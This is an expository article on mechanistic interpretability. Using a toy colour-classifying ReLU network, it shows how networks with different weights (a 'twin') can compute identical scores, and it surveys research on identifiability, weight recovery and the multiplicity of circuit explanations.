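| G = B | G − B | Yellow, green | B − G | Blue, magenta |

In each row, the corners that one network loses are the complements of those the other loses. At full saturation and brightness, the twin without G − R loses the hues from 108° to 192°, exactly opposite the range that the example network loses without R − G.

The networks can also differ in how many neurons are active for the same colour. The orange (1, 0.5, 0) activates two neurons in the example network, and removing either one leaves the label unchanged. In the twin, it activates only R − B, with a value of 1, and removing that neuron changes the label to grey. A researcher might describe "orange" as spread over two neurons in one network and stored in a single neuron in the other, although the two networks give the same score for every colour.

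### How common twins are

Reversing just one neuron changes the score. With G − R in place of R − G, the score becomes chroma − (R − G) − 0.2, so pure red scores −0.2 and the network labels it grey. Each reversed neuron subtracts a difference like this R − G, and the score stays the same only if these differences cancel. In the example network, that requires reversing all three neurons.

Ramakrishnan proved that this kind of reversal is the only further possibility for networks with one hidden layer, and gave a test that can rule it out. The test uses one row of numbers per neuron, found by multiplying the neuron's input weights by its output weight. A network passes if no output weight is zero, no two neurons share a plane, and no group of rows adds up to zero, even after changing the signs of some rows. Reordering and rescaling are then the only changes that preserve the scores. The example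 network's rows are (−1, 0, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), which add up to zero, so the network fails the test.

Biases are less of an obstacle because the output bias can absorb a leftover constant. Ramakrishnan gives a pair of networks with inputs x and y:

ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x − y + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

The leftover weights cancel and the leftover constants add up to −4, which accounts for the change from −6 to −10. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) contains a lemma under which only reordering and rescaling are possible, and this pair is a counterexample to it.

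Almost all possible weight settings pass Ramakrishnan's test, so a network with random weights practically never has a twin. But computing chroma with three neurons requires exactly the cancellation that creates a twin. In a trained network, this cancellation would probably be close but not exact. For example, one neuron in the earlier network computes R − 0.9G. Reversing all of the network's three neurons lowers the score by 0.1G, which changes the label of about 5% of the cube. The reversed network is an imperfect twin, but a test on a handful of vivid colours wouldn't reveal the difference.

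Extra neurons make exact alternatives easier to find. Suppose a network has a fourth neuron that is on throughout the cube:

s = ReLU(B − R) + ReLU(G − R) + ReLU(G − B) + ReLU(R − G + 1) − 1.2

Only one of the original neurons is reversed here, and the fourth supplies the missing R − G. The score is again chroma minus 0.2 for every colour. A network with six neurons can include both the original set and the twin set, each at half strength. Switching off R − G then leaves pure red with a score of 0.3, so red stays "coloured". Changing how much weight each set gets produces infinitely many networks with the same scores but different ablation results.

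### Recovering the weights from the answers

The twin limits what anyone can learn about a network from its scores alone. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows that in most other cases the scores are very informative. Its method follows a straight line through the input space and looks for places where the slope of the score changes. On the line from red to green in the colour cube, the example network's score falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.3 and then rises back to 0.8. The turning point is the dark yellow (0.5, 0.5, 0), which lies on the plane R = G. Searching along more short lines around that point gives the equation of the plane.

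The algorithm then checks whether the plane continues far from the point where it was found. If so, the plane belongs to a first-layer neuron, because the boundaries of deeper neurons bend. The bends show which layer a neuron is in, and their angles reveal the weights between layers.

Rolnick and Körding proved that the boundaries between linear regions determine a network's layers, hidden weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling. The proof requires that neighbouring regions have different formulas and that the boundaries of any two connected neurons cross. It also excludes some exceptional networks, which random weights have zero probability of producing. In experiments, their algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers very accurately, including networks trained on handwritten digits. In the second layer, it sometimes missed a small fraction of the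 weights.

A first-layer plane on its own fixes a neuron's weights only up to order, scale and sign, and the sign matters for the twin. In the example network, crossing the plane R = G from the wedge G > R > B to the wedge R > G > B changes the formula from G − B − 0.2 to R − B − 0.2, which adds R − G. Either a neuron R − G switching on or a neuron G − R switching off would cause this change.

Three planes give eight combinations of signs. Six leave a linear term that doesn't fit the scores, and the other two are the example network and its twin. Someone who knew there were three hidden neurons and had unlimited access to the scores could therefore narrow the network down to two candidates but not choose between them.

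Deeper networks can be ambiguous in other ways. Rolnick and Körding point out that if a neuron is always off when an earlier neuron is on, the weight between them can change slightly without affecting the output. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) constructs networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the whole network is not.

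### How many colours are enough

Rolnick and Körding's algorithm chooses each new input after seeing earlier answers. In September 2026, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues asked in *Finite Probes Suffice* how many inputs, which they call probes, would be enough if someone had to choose them all in advance.

For networks with smooth activation functions such as sigmoid or tanh, 2q + 1 probes are enough, where q is the number of parameters. A colour network with 16 parameters would need 33, and almost any 33 colours will do. If two such networks give exactly the same scores on all of them, they give the same scores everywhere. The scores must be exact, because 33 labels of "grey" or "coloured" contain far too little information. Even then, the two networks can have different weights, because different weights can produce the same function.

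Recording the hidden values as well reduces the number of probes to one more than the width of the widest layer, or four colours for the 3-3-1 shape. Undoing the sigmoid turns each recorded hidden value back into a weighted sum plus a bias. Each hidden neuron has four unknowns (three weights and a bias), and four colours supply four equations. For almost all networks, this method recovers the weights themselves.

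ReLU networks are different because, for any finite list of probes, Sarangi and colleagues can construct two different networks, each with three hidden neurons, that agree on the whole list. Three ReLU neurons can form a narrow spike that is zero everywhere except in a gap between two probes, so only a test inside the gap can detect it. They could prove only that, with enough random probes, any ReLU network that matches the target on all of them is very probably close to it on average.

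The hidden spike is harmless for stored colours. It can fit between the red values 100 and 101, where no 8-bit colour lies, and a full check covers every 8-bit colour. The twin agrees with the example network even between stored colours, but their hidden values differ. A single orange is enough to tell them apart, because it turns on two neurons in one network and one in the other.

### Different accounts of the same weights

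Suppose we know the weights and have ruled out the twin. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability then single out one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could test a huge number of candidate explanations. Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

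In one search, Méloux and colleagues started from the parts of the network, deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections and keeping the sub-networks, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each neuron in these circuits, they then looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the neuron's values, using a cut-off to decide which values counted as 1.

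In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both are", and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, replaced a neuron's value with the value it had for another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

Both searches found too many answers to single out one explanation. One found 85 circuits that could each do the task alone. Each circuit could be interpreted as logic in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. The other search covered only two algorithms, but it found 159 perfect mappings onto neurons, and both algorithms fitted.

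Méloux and colleagues repeated the work on networks of different sizes. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping from an algorithm to neurons, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to four gates. The researchers had expected this because a network that computes more functions has fewer unused parts.

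Counting these explanations overstates how much some of them differ. For one XOR network, the paper lists every successful mapping. In one mapping, a neuron represents "not both inputs are 1" and another represents "at least one input is 1". A second mapping uses the same two neurons, but the first represents "both inputs are 1" and the other "neither input is 1". The steps are the same, with the labels 0 and 1 swapped for both neurons. Other mappings use different neurons or add a redundant step, so they give different accounts of where or how the network computes XOR.

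### The same problem at the corners of the cube

XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, which gives little evidence for ruling out an explanation. The colour network has the same problem when tested only on the eight corners of the cube. At the corners, each hidden neuron is either 0 or 1 after rescaling, and no corner turns on more than one. The output neuron could be computing whether at least one neuron is on, whether exactly one is on, or whether an odd number are on. These are three of the 16 logical rules that fit.

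Testing more colours rules out the explanations that only count how many neurons are on. Orange turns on two neurons and is labelled "coloured", which rules out "exactly one" and "an odd number". The pale colour (0.6, 0.55, 0.5) turns on the same two neurons but is labelled grey, which rules out "at least one". Across the whole RGB cube, no on/off rule matches the network's labels, no matter where the cut-offs are set, because the label depends on the sum of the hidden values. That leaves the explanation that uses the values themselves.

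No smaller circuit within this network classifies even the corners of RGB space correctly, apart from leaving out the three connections whose weight is already zero. Deleting a neuron turns two coloured corners grey. Deleting only its negative input weight makes the network classify white as coloured, and deleting only its positive input weight leaves the neuron permanently off. The network has no redundant neurons because computing chroma takes three. XOR can be computed with two, but the network that Méloux and colleagues trained had six.

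### Whether one explanation is necessary

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses, including the practical view that an explanation may only need to predict what a network does and help people control it. By this standard, the swapped names don't matter, because "both" and "not both" lead to the same predictions whatever someone does to the neuron. The twins still aren't interchangeable. Switching off G − R stops the twin from calling green and cyan "coloured", but switching off any single neuron in the example network doesn't have this effect.

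Joshi, Mueller and colleagues object in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that practical success means little unless the test could have exposed a wrong explanation. Suppose someone mistakes the twin for the example network, switches off the neuron on the plane R = G and tests only yellow and blue. Both colours lie on that plane, so their labels stay the same in either network and the mistaken explanation passes, although it would fail on red.

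Another response is to set stricter standards for explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough, because simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to a single explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. In the colour network, an explanation would then have to predict the hidden values, which is enough to distinguish the twins.

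Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state which alternatives their evidence can't distinguish. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A common example is calling something "the circuit" when the experiment has shown only that it is one circuit that works. For the example network, the scores alone support the claim that three neurons each compare two channels, but not the claim that one of the neurons responds when red exceeds green.

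*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) turns similar demands into a checklist for circuits. The paper tries the checklist on a toy explanation, which meets most of the criteria but fails on repeated training runs and on ties, where two parts seem equally dispensable and the researcher has to delete one.

Having several explanations may also be acceptable. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. "Largest channel minus smallest" and "the sum of three one-sided differences" can coexist similarly, since the first describes the function and the second describes the steps that compute it. But if two explanations predict different results for the same ablation, at least one is wrong about that network.

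### From an effect to a role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many disputes of this kind come from mistaking one kind of evidence for another. Finding information in a neuron doesn't show that the network uses it, and even if changing the neuron affects the answer, that doesn't tell us what the neuron does. Knowing what each neuron does still doesn't explain how they work together.

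They cite a finding from neuroscience as a warning. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it impairs singing only for a while. The sudden change disturbs other regions that depend on the silenced one, so the immediate effect overstates what that region contributes to singing.

Their remedy is to design interventions for which rival explanations predict different results. Switching off the R − G neuron makes the network label red as grey, whether the neuron only detects that there is more red than green or measures how much more. Lowering the neuron's value by 0.1 whenever it is above 0.1 can distinguish the two explanations. If the neuron is a yes-or-no detector, it is still on, so no label should change. If it measures the difference, some colours just outside the grey prism should now be labelled grey, and in the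 example network they are.

Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and network sizes. An explanation that fails at the level of single neurons may hold at a more general level. The twins share their three planes, all their region formulas and their insensitivity to brightness, but differ in which side of each plane turns the neuron on. A description limited to the shared features is less detailed, but it applies to both.

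### Other training runs

Over many training runs, the example network and its twin should appear equally often if the channels run from −0.5 to 0.5, the training colours come evenly from the whole cube, and every starting weight is as likely to be negative as positive. Replacing each colour with its complement reverses the sign of every channel but leaves chroma, and so the label, unchanged. Reversing the signs of a network's input weights has the same effect on its hidden neurons as replacing the colours. Every run that ends in the example network therefore has an equally probable mirror-image run that ends in the twin.

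The argument fails if the channels run from 0 to 1, because taking the complement then also changes the biases. In that case, one twin might be more common. Either way, we can't tell how common an arrangement is by reading one trained network. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick note that networks with different starting weights usually end up with very different weights but compute similar functions, and that their weights may be close once their neurons are put in matching order. Reordering wouldn't bring the twins' weights together, because it can't turn R − G into G − R.

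It is also hard to tell from the weights why training arrived at them. The labels favour neither twin, so the reason a run ended with one of them must lie in its starting weights, its sample of colours or the details of the training procedure. A neat reading of the weights does not show that training favoured the mechanism it describes. Méloux and colleagues found several valid explanations even in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

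The scale of the neurons is a partial exception. Under gradient descent with very small steps and no penalty on the weights, the sum of a ReLU neuron's squared input weights and squared bias, minus its squared output weight, stays constant. If the example network had been trained this way, this quantity would have been −3.5 for neuron 1, 7.75 for neuron 2 and about 31.9 for neuron 3 from the start. The lopsided scales would then come from the starting weights and have nothing to do with colour.

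### Larger models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can look for competing explanations among a few neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each riddle, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with the ones they had when the model was given the question about the first step. In three models with roughly one to two billion parameters, the answer then began with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 cases. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

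Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons and found that the full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King riddle, the smallest subset that made the model prefer "Simba" had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. It can therefore be true that certain neurons produce the answer even when others would do so equally well. The groups kept their effect when Yavuz reworded a riddle but had much less effect on other riddles.

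Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without holding the information it seems to hold. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and the effect also appeared on new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from a different capital question changed almost nothing. The values were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that the neurons held information about any particular city.

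In large models, it is less clear whether rival circuits are different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the input data yields circuits that have different parts but are functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The results are compatible because the two papers varied different things. Together, they mean that a difference in parts isn't enough to tell whether two circuits describe the same mechanism or at least one of them is a product of the method.
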